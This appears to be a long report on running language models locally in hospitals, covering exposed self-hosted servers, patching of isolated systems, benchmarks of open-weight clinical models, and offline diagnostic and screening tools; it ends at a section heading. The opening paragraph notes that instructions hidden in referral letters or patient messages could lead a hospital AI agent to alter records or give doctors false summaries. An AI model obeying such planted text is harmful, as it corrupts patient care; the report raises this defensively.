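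Text from outside also reaches an isolated model, because hospital records contain a lot of it. Nowak and colleagues suggest that an AI agent, a model that carries out several steps by itself, would face less risk from hidden instructions if it worked only with internal databases, because that data is trusted. But Cheek (2026), in *AI Enables Both Efficiency and a New Attack Surface in US Healthcare*, points to referral letters and patients' portal messages, and notes that language models can't reliably tell instructions from data. Cheek works for a security company, but the objection is sound. A firewall would stop a manipulated agent from sending records to the internet, but not from changing an entry or giving a doctor a false summary.

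### How self-hosted servers end up on the internet

Ollama accepts requests only from the computer it runs on unless someone changes one setting. SentinelOne's *Silent Brothers* reports that 293 days of scanning found 175,108 internet-reachable Ollama servers in 130 countries. More than a third appeared only once, so the number online at any one time was much lower. LeakIX's *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed* (2026) counted only servers that required no login and found 12,269, including 1,364 in Germany.

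These scans don't show how many of the servers belong to hospitals, though a few appear to handle medical work. In *From enterprise chatbots to gooner caves*, Marr describes sending "Hello" to more than 5,000 Ollama servers. About 31% answered without asking for a login, and some replies suggested that the owner had set up the model to process sensitive medical data.

Marr's survey also shows how much a program's default settings matter. Open WebUI, the chat interface that Bonn uses, requires an account unless someone switches that off, and only 24 of more than 12,000 exposed copies lacked a login. Ollama has no login of its own, so a hospital that puts it on its network needs to add one in front of it.

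Hospitals have made similar mistakes with older systems. In *A Hidden Vulnerability in Healthcare*, Huq and Alves found 3,627 medical-imaging servers on the public internet in late 2025. Nearly all accepted connections under a default name without checking who was connecting, and 321 ran a 2009 version of an image viewer. The researchers did not open the servers, so they don't know how many held real patients' scans. Health-ISAC's *Exposed to the Bare Bone* reports 1.2 million healthcare devices and systems reachable online. Most may leak nothing, but its examples of leaked data include brain scans and X-rays stored with patients' details.

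Many of the owners probably believed their servers were private. A hospital can check whether its own servers are exposed by scanning its internet addresses from outside its network. The scan takes little effort and is worth repeating after every network change.

### Why isolated systems get fixes late

A server with internet access can download a security fix within hours. If the server is isolated, somebody has to download the fix on another machine, check it, move it across, test it and restart the service. If the hospital does this once a month, a fix waits about 15 days on average and 30 at worst. With quarterly updates, the average is about 45 days.

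Attackers can be much faster. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that Google's researchers saw one group exploit a flaw within four days of its disclosure and five more do so within seven days.

The number of fixes has also grown sharply, mostly because people now use AI to search for flaws. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) cites a public tracker that had recorded 97,664 flaws for 2026 by November 14, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025. Another count had passed 100,000 the day before. Microsoft fixed 1,415 flaws in October 2026, up from about 100 a month in the past, according to Hinton (2026), in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*.

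The danger has grown more slowly than these totals. Attackers exploit only about 1.4% of recorded flaws, a share Cornelißen reports as stable. Hinton cites figures from security researchers at Cisco Talos showing that published flaws rose 105% in a year while additions to the US government's list of exploited flaws rose 37%. Attackers were already using only one of Microsoft's 1,415 October flaws. A hospital therefore doesn't need to rush every fix. Abdullahi (2026), in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*, recommends prioritizing fixes by whether attackers are using the flaw, how exposed the affected system is and how serious its failure would be. An isolated model server is less exposed, so many of its fixes can wait for the monthly update.

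The firewall in front of the server usually needs patching promptly. Greig reports that 14% of the flaws exploited between January and August 2026 were in security appliances and other devices at the edge of a network. If isolation depends on one such device, a flaw in it can expose the server. At Bonn, an attacker who got past the firewall would still face separate rules on the server.

Patching internal systems also becomes urgent once an attack can spread by itself. In May 2017, the WannaCry worm disrupted about a third of NHS hospital trusts in England, two months after Microsoft had released the relevant fix. Britain's National Audit Office found that every infected NHS organisation had been running unpatched or unsupported versions of Windows.

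Internet access doesn't guarantee prompt updates either. Malware Patrol's *Over 14,000 Ollama Instances Exposed to the Internet* found that only about 7% of a sample of 4,400 servers ran the latest version. The fix for the Ollama memory flaw came out on February 25, 2026, and the flaw was publicly disclosed on May 5, so a hospital with monthly updates would have had the fix before the disclosure. NewMaxx advised Windows users to turn off Ollama's automatic updates because the updater itself had unpatched flaws. A monthly schedule is reasonable for an isolated server if the hospital can also install an urgent fix within a few days.

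Each update could also bring in a corrupted file. Before approving a project, UK LLC, a closed environment for health research, requires researchers to name any AI model they want to import and link to its source. This shows where a file came from, but not that it is harmless. A checksum, a short code calculated from the file's contents, can show that nobody altered the file after its publisher released it, but it doesn't help if the publisher's own copy was malicious. *Asan Medical Center Air-Gapped AI* (2026), a blog post by the security company Security Arsenal, advises scanning files in a separate transfer area before importing them. Hospitals can also choose safetensors, a file format that holds only the model's numbers, over older formats that can run hidden code when opened.

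All this takes staff time, which hospitals may leave out of their budgets. University Medicine Magdeburg in Germany runs a 90-billion-parameter model for 322 registered users on a server with one data-centre GPU. Grünig, Kriebel and colleagues (2026), in *Implementation and User Evaluation of an On-Premise Large Language Model*, estimate that it costs €150 per million tokens, about ten times the price of a public cloud service. The true ratio could be higher, because the estimate excludes maintenance, upgrades and security patches. It could also be lower, because the estimate assumes that the server produces only 25.3 tokens a second, and serving several users at once would reduce the cost per token.

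### When a closed network needs outside information

On May 18, 2026, Asan Medical Center in Seoul announced a language-model service that searches the hospital's clinical guidelines and internal rules and has no connection to the internet, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Asan Medical Center Implements Private AI Knowledge Search System on Closed Network*. The software finds relevant passages, passes them to the model and shows staff which documents the answer came from.

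In Asan's example, a doctor asks for the first steps in treating suspected sepsis. That question contains no patient data, so isolation protects very little, although it helps if staff add details about a patient. Asan's claim that searching real documents "structurally prevents" invented answers is too strong, because a model can still misread the right document or rely on an outdated one.

Outdated documents are a particular risk on a closed network. Asan plans to add a separate search engine that sends questions to the internet after removing details that identify the patient. This would reopen a route out of the hospital, and its safety would depend on software that can miss some of those details. Importing new guidelines on a schedule would be safer, because no questions would leave the hospital. Asan has published no security tests or accuracy figures, so its account is much weaker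 evidence than Bonn's.

### Are cloud providers more secure?

Large cloud companies can install fixes faster than most hospitals, but one failure can affect many customers. In 2023, hackers linked to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read email at 22 organisations, and a US government review board concluded that Microsoft could have prevented the breach.

Health-data companies have had even larger breaches. In February 2024, attackers used a stolen password to enter the systems of Change Healthcare, an American company that processes medical claims. The remote-access page did not require a second proof of identity. The breach affected about 193 million people, far more than a breach at any single hospital could.

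Cloud customers make mistakes too. Of the exposed imaging servers that Huq and Alves found, 31% were in a cloud and 69% were on-premises. These shares don't show which arrangement is safer, because nobody knows the total number of imaging servers in each.

A model running in the cloud can also be isolated from the internet. The UK's Department for Business and Trade's *Using self-hosted large language models (LLMs) securely in government* (2025) describes open-weight models running in Amazon's cloud, inside a private network cut off from the public internet. The radiology society RSNA gives hospitals a similar design as an example. Amazon maintains the machines, while the customer decides who can reach the model and whether it can send anything out.

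A hospital has good reason to copy Bonn if its security team can test its barriers, install updates every month and respond to urgent flaws within days. A small clinic without such a team would probably be safer using an isolated network in a well-run cloud, if the law allows it, than an on-site server that nobody updates.

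## Which clinical tasks do locally run language models do well enough?

A language model on a hospital's own hardware can now rewrite a clinical text or answer questions about a patient's record well enough to be useful, as long as a clinician checks the result. A much smaller model trained only for extraction is usually better for extracting many kinds of fact from thousands of notes. Suggesting diagnoses and treatments is the weakest use of a local model, because its mistakes there are more dangerous and harder to spot.

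### Seven tasks at Lausanne

The Lausanne evaluation, *"Small" Large Language Models in the Hospital*, is the broadest test of small models on real records. Xu, Pythoud and colleagues (2026) ran six models with 8 to 24 billion parameters on French documents from the hospital. They gave each model instructions but no worked examples.

Three of the seven tasks use the F1 score, which combines recall (the share of true items a model finds) with precision (the share of its answers that are right). F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is low if either recall or precision is low.

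| Task | Test material | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a planted fact | 500 discharge letters | F1 of 0.998 |
| Finding identifiers | 3,687 documents | F1 of 0.34 |
| Finding side effects of cancer immunotherapy | 400 discharge letters | F1 of 0.35 |
| Translating from French to English | 20 discharge letters | Clinicians satisfied with three models |
| Summarising for clinicians | 40 discharge letters | Word-overlap score of 0.17 |
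| Rewriting for patients | 14 discharge letters | Clinicians dissatisfied with readability and tone |
| Suggesting diagnoses and treatment | 10 neurology cases | No model satisfactory on any criterion |

For the first task, the researchers added two sentences, placed far apart, to half of the letters. One gave a dinosaur's name and the other its colour. The model then had to say what colour the dinosaur was. Llama 3.1, with only 8 billion parameters, was almost always right. This is encouraging for looking things up, but a dinosaur stands out in a medical letter. Finding the latest of twelve potassium results is harder because the wrong answers look like the right one.

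The models did badly at finding names, dates, phone numbers and other identifiers. Five of the six scored zero on names, and one of those answered "John Doe" every time. A small RoBERTa-type model, which labels words instead of writing text, scored 0.94 after training on 3,010 annotated documents from the hospital.

The published scores of 0.94 and 0.34 somewhat exaggerate the gap, because they appear to be different kinds of average. A plain average over the seven kinds of identifier gives 0.90 for the small model and 0.39 for the best language model. Xu and colleagues also don't say whether the small model's training documents were among the test documents, which would inflate its score. Neither problem could explain so wide a gap. But some of the language models' failures look like misunderstandings of the task, since none of them scored above 0.06 on phone numbers, which a simple pattern-matching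 rule can find.

Translation went much better. Four clinicians were satisfied with Falcon3, Llama 3.1 and Mistral Small. Falcon3 and Llama 3.1 each added invented content to one of the 20 letters, and Mistral Small added none. Those counts are too small to rank the models, because a model that invents content in one translation in ten would still have a 12% chance of inventing none in 20. The clinicians rated Phi-4 only neutral, although an automatic similarity measure ranked it first, so a hospital shouldn't choose a translation model by such a measure alone.

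The poor result for summaries is weak evidence. No clinician rated the summaries, and the score measures how much of a reference text's wording appears in the summary. The researchers don't describe the reference. If it was the original letter, even a perfect 300-word summary of a 1,500-word letter could not score much above 0.2.

Clinicians read the versions written for patients and found the diagnoses acceptable, but rated the treatment plans and patient instructions below neutral. The patient versions scored no better than the original letters on an automatic readability index.

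For decision support, the models received notes, test results and examination findings without the final diagnosis. Three clinicians mostly rated the suggestions between dissatisfied and neutral. Ten cases are too few to identify the best model, but enough to conclude that all six fail too often for this use.

### What held the Lausanne models back

The study appeared in September 2026, but its models date from 2024 and early 2025. It used no fine-tuning (further training on examples of the task) or document retrieval, and it left out larger quantized models.

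Examples in the prompt might have helped with identifiers. In *Benchmarking transformer-based models for medical record de-identification*, GPT-4 had an F1 score of 0.898 when given ten examples, close to the 0.910 of a model fine-tuned for the task. GPT-4 is far larger than the models tested in Lausanne, so a small model may gain less from examples.

The hospital's three GPUs, each with 24 GB of memory, were about ten years old. They could not handle the 16-bit format that some of the models came in, so the researchers stored those models at 32 bits. At that precision, a 24-billion-parameter model needs 96 GB, more than the 72 GB available, so part of it had to run from ordinary memory, which makes answers slower but not worse.

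The server had ample room for a better model, the 4-bit version of Qwen3-30B-A3B, which did well on the Finnish cancer records. Running it would depend on whether the software supports such old cards.

Medical training did not make up for small size in the two Meditron3 models, which are medical versions of general models. They did worse than the other models on most tasks, and one invented content in 11 of 20 translations. Xu and colleagues suspect that the medical training weakened general skills such as following instructions.

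### How close are newer open-weight models to proprietary ones?

On some tests, the gap between local and cloud models is now small. Munim, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Adapting On-Device LLMs for Clinical Decision Support*, gave models 207 published radiology cases, each with the patient's history, a written description of the scans and a list of possible diagnoses. Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight model from Google, chose the correct diagnosis in 86.5% of cases. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 scored 89.4% and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 91.8%. The margin of error is about five points either way, so Gemma 4 and GPT-5.1 may be equally good at this task.

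Gemma 4 31B needs about 18 GB of memory when quantized to 4 bits, which a consumer GPU can provide. Fine-tuning can also help a model of about that size. Qwen3.5-35B's score rose from 84.1% to 87.9% after training on 1,895 older cases from the same collection.

The test is easier than work on a ward, because a radiologist had already described the scans and the right answer was always on the list of diagnoses. Munim and colleagues report that 87% of the errors were clinically plausible, but this is largely because the models had to choose from a list of plausible diagnoses. Doctors are also less likely to notice a plausible mistake. The researchers ran the open-weight models through online services and only calculated how much memory the 4-bit versions would need, so the scores may not hold for those compressed versions.

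The gap is much wider when a model must make several decisions at once. Bahaaeldin, Nowak and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of structured output constraints*, tested models on 100 imaging requests that a radiologist at Bonn wrote to resemble real ones. For each request, a model chose between CT and MRI, named the body region, selected the contrast phase and judged the urgency. GPT-5-Thinking got all four right in 76% of cases, and the best open-weight models in 41%. A third-year trainee scored 80% and a first-year trainee 19%. The open-weight models usually chose the right scanner and region but often misjudged urgency.

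The answer format mattered almost as much as the choice of model. When answers had to follow a fixed format that other software could read, GPT-5-Thinking fell from 76% to 53%, Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 53% to 66%, and the open-weight models barely changed. For a hospital that wants to pass answers straight to its scheduling system, the gap between the proprietary and open-weight models would therefore be 25 points instead of 35.

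Another comparison used real German discharge letters. In *Zero-Shot Classification of Postoperative Complications From Real-World Discharge Letters*, Warmer, Arzideh and colleagues (2026) asked models to grade the complications of liver surgery on a standard eight-step scale. On the 50 letters that every model read, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro each graded 78% correctly and the open-weight models 60% to 70%, so the best open-weight model got only four fewer letters right than either proprietary model.

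An 8-billion-parameter model running on one workstation GPU graded complications correctly in 76.8% of all 650 letters, and a 235-billion-parameter model on four data-centre GPUs did so in 77.5%. About half of the patients had no complications and were easy to grade. When each grade counted equally, the small model's average F1 score was 0.50 and the large model's was 0.63. The small model also declined to answer for 36 letters when asked only whether the complications were minor or major.

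For answering patients' questions, choosing the right open-weight model matters more than choosing the largest one that fits. In *Promising performance of locally deployed large language models*, Lanter, Masel and colleagues (2026) wrote 20 questions like those patients ask after orthopaedic surgery. Four blinded surgeons scored the answers from 0 to 1. Claude 4.5 Sonnet averaged 0.95, GPT-5 0.94 and the open-weight gpt-oss-120b 0.87.

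Apertus, an open-weight Swiss model with 70 billion parameters, averaged 0.69. At least one reviewer found harmful content in nine of its 20 answers and fabrication in eleven. For the other three models, reviewers flagged harm in at most 3.8% of ratings. Lanter and colleagues suggest that a small model trained on orthopaedic guidelines could outperform the commercial models, but they did not test this.

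*LiveMedBench* (2026) automatically grades answers to difficult clinical questions. The best proprietary model also scored highest here, with GPT-5.2 at 39.2% and gpt-oss-120b at 25.0%. However, Gemini 3 Pro, which is also proprietary, scored only 18.3%.

The table groups the open-weight models by the GPU memory they would need if quantized to 4 bits. Most of the researchers ran them on larger machines.

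| Test | Fits a 24 GB GPU | Fits an 80 GB GPU | Needs several GPUs | Best proprietary model | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a diagnosis from a list | Gemma 4 31B, 86.5% | gpt-oss-120b, 83.1% | DeepSeek-R1, 81.6% | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 91.8% | Munim and colleagues |
| Four imaging decisions, all right | MedGemma 27B, 34% | gpt-oss-120b, 41% | Qwen3-235B, 41% | GPT-5-Thinking, 76% | Bahaaeldin and colleagues |
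| Answering patients' questions | – | gpt-oss-120b, 0.87 | – | Claude 4.5 Sonnet, 0.95 | Lanter and colleagues |
| Difficult clinical questions | Qwen3-14B, 15.4% | gpt-oss-120b, 25.0% | GLM-4.5, 22.5% | GPT-5.2, 39.2% | *LiveMedBench* |

In these tests, models that need several GPUs did no better than gpt-oss-120b, which fits on one. Results were similar for multilingual medical questions in *Toward Global Large Language Models in Medicine* (2026), where gpt-oss-120b scored 74.7% and DeepSeek-R1, which has more than five times as many parameters, scored 74.6%. The smaller gpt-oss-20b scored 67.4%. A hospital should therefore test a recent model that fits on one GPU before buying an eight-GPU server.

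### Working from a text, extracting facts and making judgments

Local models do best when the answer is already in the text they receive. In the imaging study, radiologists judged that the open-weight models made the original request clearer in 92% to 98% of cases, without inventing anything. The same models got all four imaging decisions right less than half the time. *BIT.UA-AAUBS at ArchEHR-QA 2026* (2026), an entry in a contest on answering questions from supplied patient records, found that MedGemma 27B performed nearly as well as much larger proprietary models. Radiologists in the Bonn pilot also preferred the model's reworked texts to its draft conclusions.

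Such tasks are also safer because a clinician can compare the output with the source. Omissions are harder to catch than invented details, since the reader has to notice that something is missing. Giving a model the source text isn't always enough, though. In the Lausanne letters for patients, the models often described the treatment plan badly even though it was included in their input.

Extraction is harder when a fact can appear in many forms. *Labeling Clinical Notes With Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Nazmifar and colleagues, 2026) tested 46 models on whether each of 380 American hospital notes showed any of 29 conditions, such as diabetes or heart failure. Sometimes the only clue was a drug or a test result. The open-weight Llama 3.3 70B had an F1 score of 0.725, about the same as Claude 3.5 Sonnet (0.722) and GPT-4o (0.707). The 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 scored 0.664. All of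 these models are at least a generation old.

Even the best of them, Llama 3.3 70B, made too many errors to work unsupervised. It missed 24% of the conditions, and 30% of its positive answers were wrong. Some of these apparent errors may be mistakes in the reference labels, because a single medical student or trainee radiologist labelled each note under supervision. A model with this level of accuracy could suggest patients for a research study, but it should not add diagnoses to anyone's record unless someone checks them.

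Cancer staging combines extraction with judgment. In *Automated Esophageal Cancer Staging From Free-Text Radiology Reports*, Yao, Cen and colleagues (2025) ran three models with 70 to 72 billion parameters on eight GPUs at Shanghai Chest Hospital. The models read the scan reports of 200 patients and estimated the stage of each cancer before surgery. The researchers compared the estimates with what pathologists found in the removed tissue.

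| | Correct stage |
|---|---|
| INF-72B | 61.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 46.0% |
| Clinicians | 39.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 39.0% |

The published margins of error, about one point either way, are too narrow for a sample of 200 patients. A realistic margin is about seven points, so only INF-72B clearly beat the clinicians. At least one of the researchers works for the company that developed INF-72B, and other hospitals would need to confirm the result.

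The type of error matters too. Clinicians judged 38 of the 46 early cancers to be more advanced than they were, while INF-72B did so for 13. But INF-72B mistook 12 of the 132 locally advanced cancers for early ones, an error that could lead to too little treatment and that clinicians made only three times.

Yao and colleagues required the model to quote the passages that supported its answer, and software rejected the answer if a quotation did not appear in the report. With this check, and with the official staging rules in the prompt, INF-72B improved from 53% to 61.5%. Other hospitals could copy the check. It catches invented quotations, but the model can still misread a real one.

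Large open-weight models can match proprietary ones of the same generation in complex cases. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Application of Large Language Models in Complex Clinical Cases*, tested treatment recommendations for 80 patients at a hospital in Guangzhou, each with disease in at least two organ systems. Two surgeons scored each answer from 1 to 5 for agreement with a specialist team's decisions. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 4.19 and OpenAI's o1 averaged 4.15. Llama 3 averaged 2.86 with 70 billion parameters and 2.70 with 8 billion.

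DeepSeek-R1's output still contained a false or unsupported statement in six of the 80 cases. The model also needs a large server, so Huang and colleagues are wrong to suggest that a hospital could use it at no direct cost.

### Why can a small specialised model beat a larger general one?

Newer and larger models still have the problem with identifiers that was found in Lausanne. *Fine-Grained Japanese Clinical Named Entity Recognition* (Han, Yagahara and colleagues, 2026) tested models on finding and labelling every clinical item in sentences from published Japanese case reports. The 113 possible labels also recorded whether a finding belonged to the patient or someone else, and whether the doctor had confirmed it or ruled it out.

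| Model | Training for this task | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Two BERT models | 1,672 labelled sentences | 0.84 |
| MedGemma 27B | None | 0.34 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | None | 0.30 |
| gpt-oss-120b | None | 0.27 |
| Eight language models, 13 to 70 billion parameters | The same sentences | 0.88–0.91 |

BERT is an older and much smaller type of model, from which RoBERTa derives. It easily outperformed language models that had not been trained on the task, because the task depends on the annotators' conventions. For example, a model could reasonably label "superficial dermis" as one piece of tissue or as a tissue and a position, but only one of these matches the reference. A model learns such conventions much more easily from hundreds of labelled sentences than from a written instruction.

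BERT also has a simpler job, because it only labels each word in the text and so cannot invent an item, while a generative model has to write out the whole list. When Han and colleagues limited answers to 900 tokens, the trained language models reached the limit on about a fifth of the sentences. Those sentences contained half of all the items, and the models' scores fell to between 0.82 and 0.83, just below BERT's. Forcing untrained models to use the correct output format barely helped, so formatting errors do not explain their low scores.

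Training on the task made far more difference than model size. The larger language models beat BERT by four to seven points once they were trained on the same sentences and given enough output space to answer. But they needed two to four 48 GB GPUs to run, while a BERT model can run on a CPU. A hospital with a million notes to process may reasonably choose BERT despite its lower score.

Training a model on medicine in general does not replace training it on the task. Before training on the task, the medical model Med42-70B scored 0.14 and the general-purpose Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.27. Afterward, their scores were almost equal.

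The usual obstacle to a specialised model is the cost of labelling examples. In *SHIELD*, Posada (2026) reduced this cost for de-identification by using large language models to train a small one that a hospital can run behind its own firewall. The small model and the dataset of 1,381 labelled notes are public. *Towards Fair and Efficient De-identification* (2026) reports that two large models (70 and 72 billion parameters) used directly, with instructions but no fine-tuning, found most identifiers but also marked too much other text.

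A small trained model does only the task it was trained on, so it is the better choice when a hospital asks the same question of thousands of documents. A general language model is more practical when the questions change from day to day, because nobody could label examples for each one.

### What did staff in Magdeburg think of their local model?

University Medicine Magdeburg surveyed users of its 90-billion-parameter model two months after launch. Of the 322 registered users, 98 responded and 91 completed the questionnaire. Those who completed it were 40 administrators, 27 healthcare staff and 24 researchers.

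About 63% of respondents used the model at least once a week, and 44% said it saved them at least half an hour a week. Seventy per cent were satisfied with its speed and reliability, and about 60% with the quality of its answers. In written comments, 34 people criticised the quality, and 12 of them mentioned false answers such as invented references.

Administrators mostly used the model for letters and for finding information. Healthcare staff wrote fewer letters with it but used it more for decision support, the kind of task on which Lausanne's smaller models did worst.

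The survey shows that a local model can be useful enough for some staff to keep using it. It doesn't show how widely that holds, because only about a fifth of the hospital employees it was intended for had registered, and people who like a tool are more likely to answer questions about it. Grünig and colleagues did not measure the time saved or check any answers, so satisfied users may have missed errors.

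### What evidence would show that a local model is good enough?

Xu and colleagues recommend that each hospital define the task and the errors that matter, build a test set from its own records, have the results rated for safety as well as accuracy, and study the failures. Defining the errors comes first because it determines how many test cases the hospital needs. A hospital may tolerate clumsy phrasing in one letter out of five, but not a wrong drug dose in one out of a hundred.

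Small tests cannot rule out rare errors. The table shows how high the true rate of serious errors could still be, with 95% confidence, when reviewers find none.

| Outputs reviewed | Serious errors found | True rate could be as high as |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 26% |
| 20 | 0 | 14% |
| 100 | 0 | 3% |
| 300 | 0 | 1% |

By this standard, no study here shows that a local model is safe without human review. Most of the tests in which clinicians read a model's output used 10 to 100 cases.

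A hospital also needs to know how often its own experts agree, because it shouldn't expect a model to agree with them more than they agree with each other. In the liver-surgery study by Warmer and colleagues, a second surgeon graded 65 of the letters. On a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, the two surgeons reached 0.75. The open-weight models' agreement with the first surgeon ranged from 0.54 to 0.66.

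If staff will check every answer, the hospital should test the model and the clinician together. In the imaging study, the first-year trainee's score rose from 19% to 65% with GPT-5-Thinking's help, though the model alone scored 76%. This result comes from one trainee who repeated the same 100 requests, and the experiment was not run with a local model. A weaker model might help less, or might mislead an inexperienced doctor who cannot tell when it is wrong.

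The time staff spend checking drafts also matters. If a model saves five minutes of writing but its draft takes six minutes to verify, each letter takes a minute longer, and staff will be tempted to skip the check. A trial should measure the time from opening the record to signing the letter, with and without the model.

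## How do models work in clinics with no connection, and in hospitals during an outage?

A rural clinic may go for days without an internet connection, and a city hospital can lose its connection, or its own computers, without warning. Developers prepare for this in three ways. Some build software that runs only offline. Some run the model on site and exchange data with a central system whenever a connection is available. Others run the main model in a cloud and keep a simpler method on site for when staff can't reach the cloud.

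### Aletheia, a diagnostic aid that never connects

Joseph Walusimbi and colleagues at Soroti University in Uganda built *Aletheia* for clinics where one clinical officer (a health worker who diagnoses and treats patients without being a doctor) may see 80 to 120 people a day, with less than five minutes for each. The program runs on a laptop with 8 GB of memory and no separate GPU. Its model is a 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, which the researchers trained further on 27,000 examples covering 50 conditions, with extra weight on those common in East Africa. Quantization reduces the model to 1.93 GB, and the program's memory use peaked at about 3.3 GB.

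The clinical officer enters the patient's age band, sex and symptoms, and how long the symptoms have lasted. The program first suggests follow-up questions and a provisional list of diagnoses. It then recommends tests. Once the officer enters the results, it offers a likely diagnosis and options for managing it. Each step takes 40 to 60 seconds, so the three together take about half of a five-minute consultation, though the officer can examine the patient while waiting.

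Reducing the number of threads (streams of instructions) made the model much faster. The laptop's processor had four cores, each able to run two threads at once. The model generated 4.1 tokens a second with all eight threads and 7.1 with four, because threads that share a core compete for it. Using four threads shortened a step from 79 seconds to 46. The installer now tries several settings and keeps the fastest.

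Many patients have the same symptoms during malaria season, so the officer can also save the answer from a finished step and reuse it for a similar case. The program labels every reused answer with its date and origin, and the officer can still run the model again.

Ordinary code refuses questions about doses before the model starts. A small language model asked for a newborn's gentamicin dose will usually give one, whatever its instructions, and a wrong number could kill the child. The code searches the officer's text for both words that ask for something and words that indicate a hazard, such as a sedative or a child's weight. Because it requires both, it lets through a history that only mentions an antibiotic the patient has already had. The code's behaviour stays the same if the developers retrain or replace the model, and anyone can test it.

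The code made no mistakes on 21 test questions, but only nine of those called for a refusal. With so few, it could still miss up to 28% of dangerous requests (at 95% confidence). It checks only what the officer types, so it would not catch a dose that appeared unprompted in the model's treatment options.

The evidence that Aletheia diagnoses correctly is weak. Its first suggestion was right in 8 of 10 test cases, and the right diagnosis was among its top three in all ten. With so few cases, the first result is compatible with a true rate from 49% to 94%. The test cases also came from the same handwritten templates that produced 60% of the training examples. The test therefore shows that the model learned the templates, but it is much weaker evidence of how the model would perform on a patient with a vague or contradictory history.

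The model scored only 20% on recommending tests. Walusimbi and colleagues say the strict scoring marked some clinically acceptable answers as wrong, but they still call this step the system's weakest link. The final diagnosis depends on this step because the officer has to enter the results of the right tests.

The expected calibration error was 0.275, several times that of the risk models described earlier, and calibration was worst for the most critical conditions. The program therefore ranks diagnoses and shows a proportional bar for each, rather than using the probability as its main signal. A long bar can still make a diagnosis look more certain than it is.

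Two clinicians on the research team are trying Aletheia on cases from their own practice, and the team plans a study of at least 500 patients. Two other team members run the company that intends to sell it. Nobody has yet measured whether clinical officers diagnose better with Aletheia than without it, so clinics shouldn't rely on it for patient care.

### Retinal screening on a phone

Offline tools that perform a single task have had much larger trials. Some screen for retinal damage from diabetes, which can occur long before a patient notices any loss of sight. A health worker photographs the back of each eye with a smartphone-based camera, and software on the phone reports within seconds whether the patient needs a specialist.

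Sam, Rizwan and colleagues tested one such system on general outpatients in Monrovia, Liberia (*Real-world validation of an AI-based non-mydriatic fundus camera*, 2026). Kemp, Bascaran and colleagues tested an earlier version on people with diabetes in Dominica (*Real-world evaluation of smartphone-based artificial intelligence to screen for diabetic retinopathy*, 2023). Sosale, Aravind and colleagues did the same in India (*Simple, Mobile-based Artificial Intelligence Algorithm in the detection of Diabetic Retinopathy*, 2020). *Real-world artificial intelligence-based opportunistic screening for diabetic retinopathy* covers an offline system in Australian clinics.

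Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom a test flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the test clears. The table counts only disease serious enough for referral. The Indian accuracy figures are the ones Sam and colleagues cite.

| Country | People analysed | Sensitivity | Specificity | Left out for lack of a usable image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberia | 1,198 | 90.9% | 99.7% | 25% |
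| Dominica | 535 | 81.4% | 91.5% | 9% |
| India | 900 | 93.0% | 92.5% | at most 2% |
| Australia | 203 | 96.9% | 87.7% | 14% |

The Liberian sensitivity is based on 11 people, of whom the software found ten, so the true figure could be as low as 59%. The estimate from Dominica is firmer because 215 patients there needed referral. The researchers in Dominica ran the software after the clinics had finished, so staff couldn't retake photographs that it flagged as poor, which may have lowered the result somewhat.

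Sam and colleagues report that 11.7% of people had no usable image, but that figure excludes 232 others whose eyes the camera could not photograph, mostly because of dense cataracts. Counting both groups, the test failed for 391 of 1,589 adults (25%). Even after those exclusions, 28 of the 80 people with known diabetes (35%), the patients who most needed the test, had no usable image of either eye.

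The advantage of an offline device is that staff can take it to people's homes. *Reach and implementation of human and AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening models* (Chauhan, Vale and colleagues, 2025) reports an Indian trial in which 13% of eligible people declined screening at home, while 40% declined when they had to travel to a health centre. Home screening took 48 minutes per person, compared with 28 at the health centre. The phone produced its result on the spot, but patients could wait up to a week for the report.

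Patients who need treatment must still reach a specialist. In Liberia, only 218 of the 739 people whom staff referred to the eye clinic had a full examination there.

### Tuberculosis screening with a portable X-ray

Software can also score a chest X-ray for signs of tuberculosis, so that staff send only people with high scores for a sputum test. According to *Analysis of tuberculosis prevalence surveys in Africa*, such software can run on a local server without an internet connection.

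*Comparing tuberculosis symptom screening to chest X-ray with artificial intelligence* (John, Abdulkarim and colleagues, 2023) describes screening at 66 camps in rural Nigeria with a battery-powered X-ray machine and a laptop. The equipment fitted into two suitcases, and software on the laptop scored each image in a few seconds. *Performance of universal and stratified computer-aided detection thresholds* (Sung, Kitonsa and colleagues, 2025) reports on the use of the same brand of software in Uganda. *Evaluation of an ultra-portable X-ray system with automated interpretation* (Salindri, Bampi and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of another product in a Brazilian prison.

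| Study | People analysed | Sensitivity | Specificity | Without a usable result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 1,021 | 89.4% | 62.8% | up to 3% |
| Uganda | 45,758 | 79.1% | 94.8% | 1% |
| Brazil | 3,399 | 88.5% | 70% | under 0.1% |

The software was probably nearly as good at clearing healthy people in Nigeria as in Uganda. John and colleagues calculated accuracy only among people who gave sputum, and they asked for sputum only from people with symptoms or a fairly high score. This left out most healthy people with clear X-rays.

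Sung and colleagues included such people but did not test anyone who scored below 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. They assumed instead that one in 1,000 of these low scorers had tuberculosis. More than four-fifths of participants scored that low, so if the true figure were three in 1,000, sensitivity would fall from 79.1% to 65.6%.

The Brazilian figures are the most reliable because Salindri and colleagues requested sputum from everyone, whatever the X-ray showed. But they chose the cut-off score using data from the same prisoners, so the cut-off might work less well elsewhere.

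Few of the X-ray images were unusable, partly because the condition of a patient's eyes doesn't affect an X-ray. Electricity is a bigger problem. *Early Evaluation of an Ultra-Portable X-ray System for Tuberculosis Active Case Finding* found that one machine took about 42 images per charge instead of the advertised 100. The Nigerian team had to buy a spare battery for its laptop.

### Sending data later, or falling back on a simpler model

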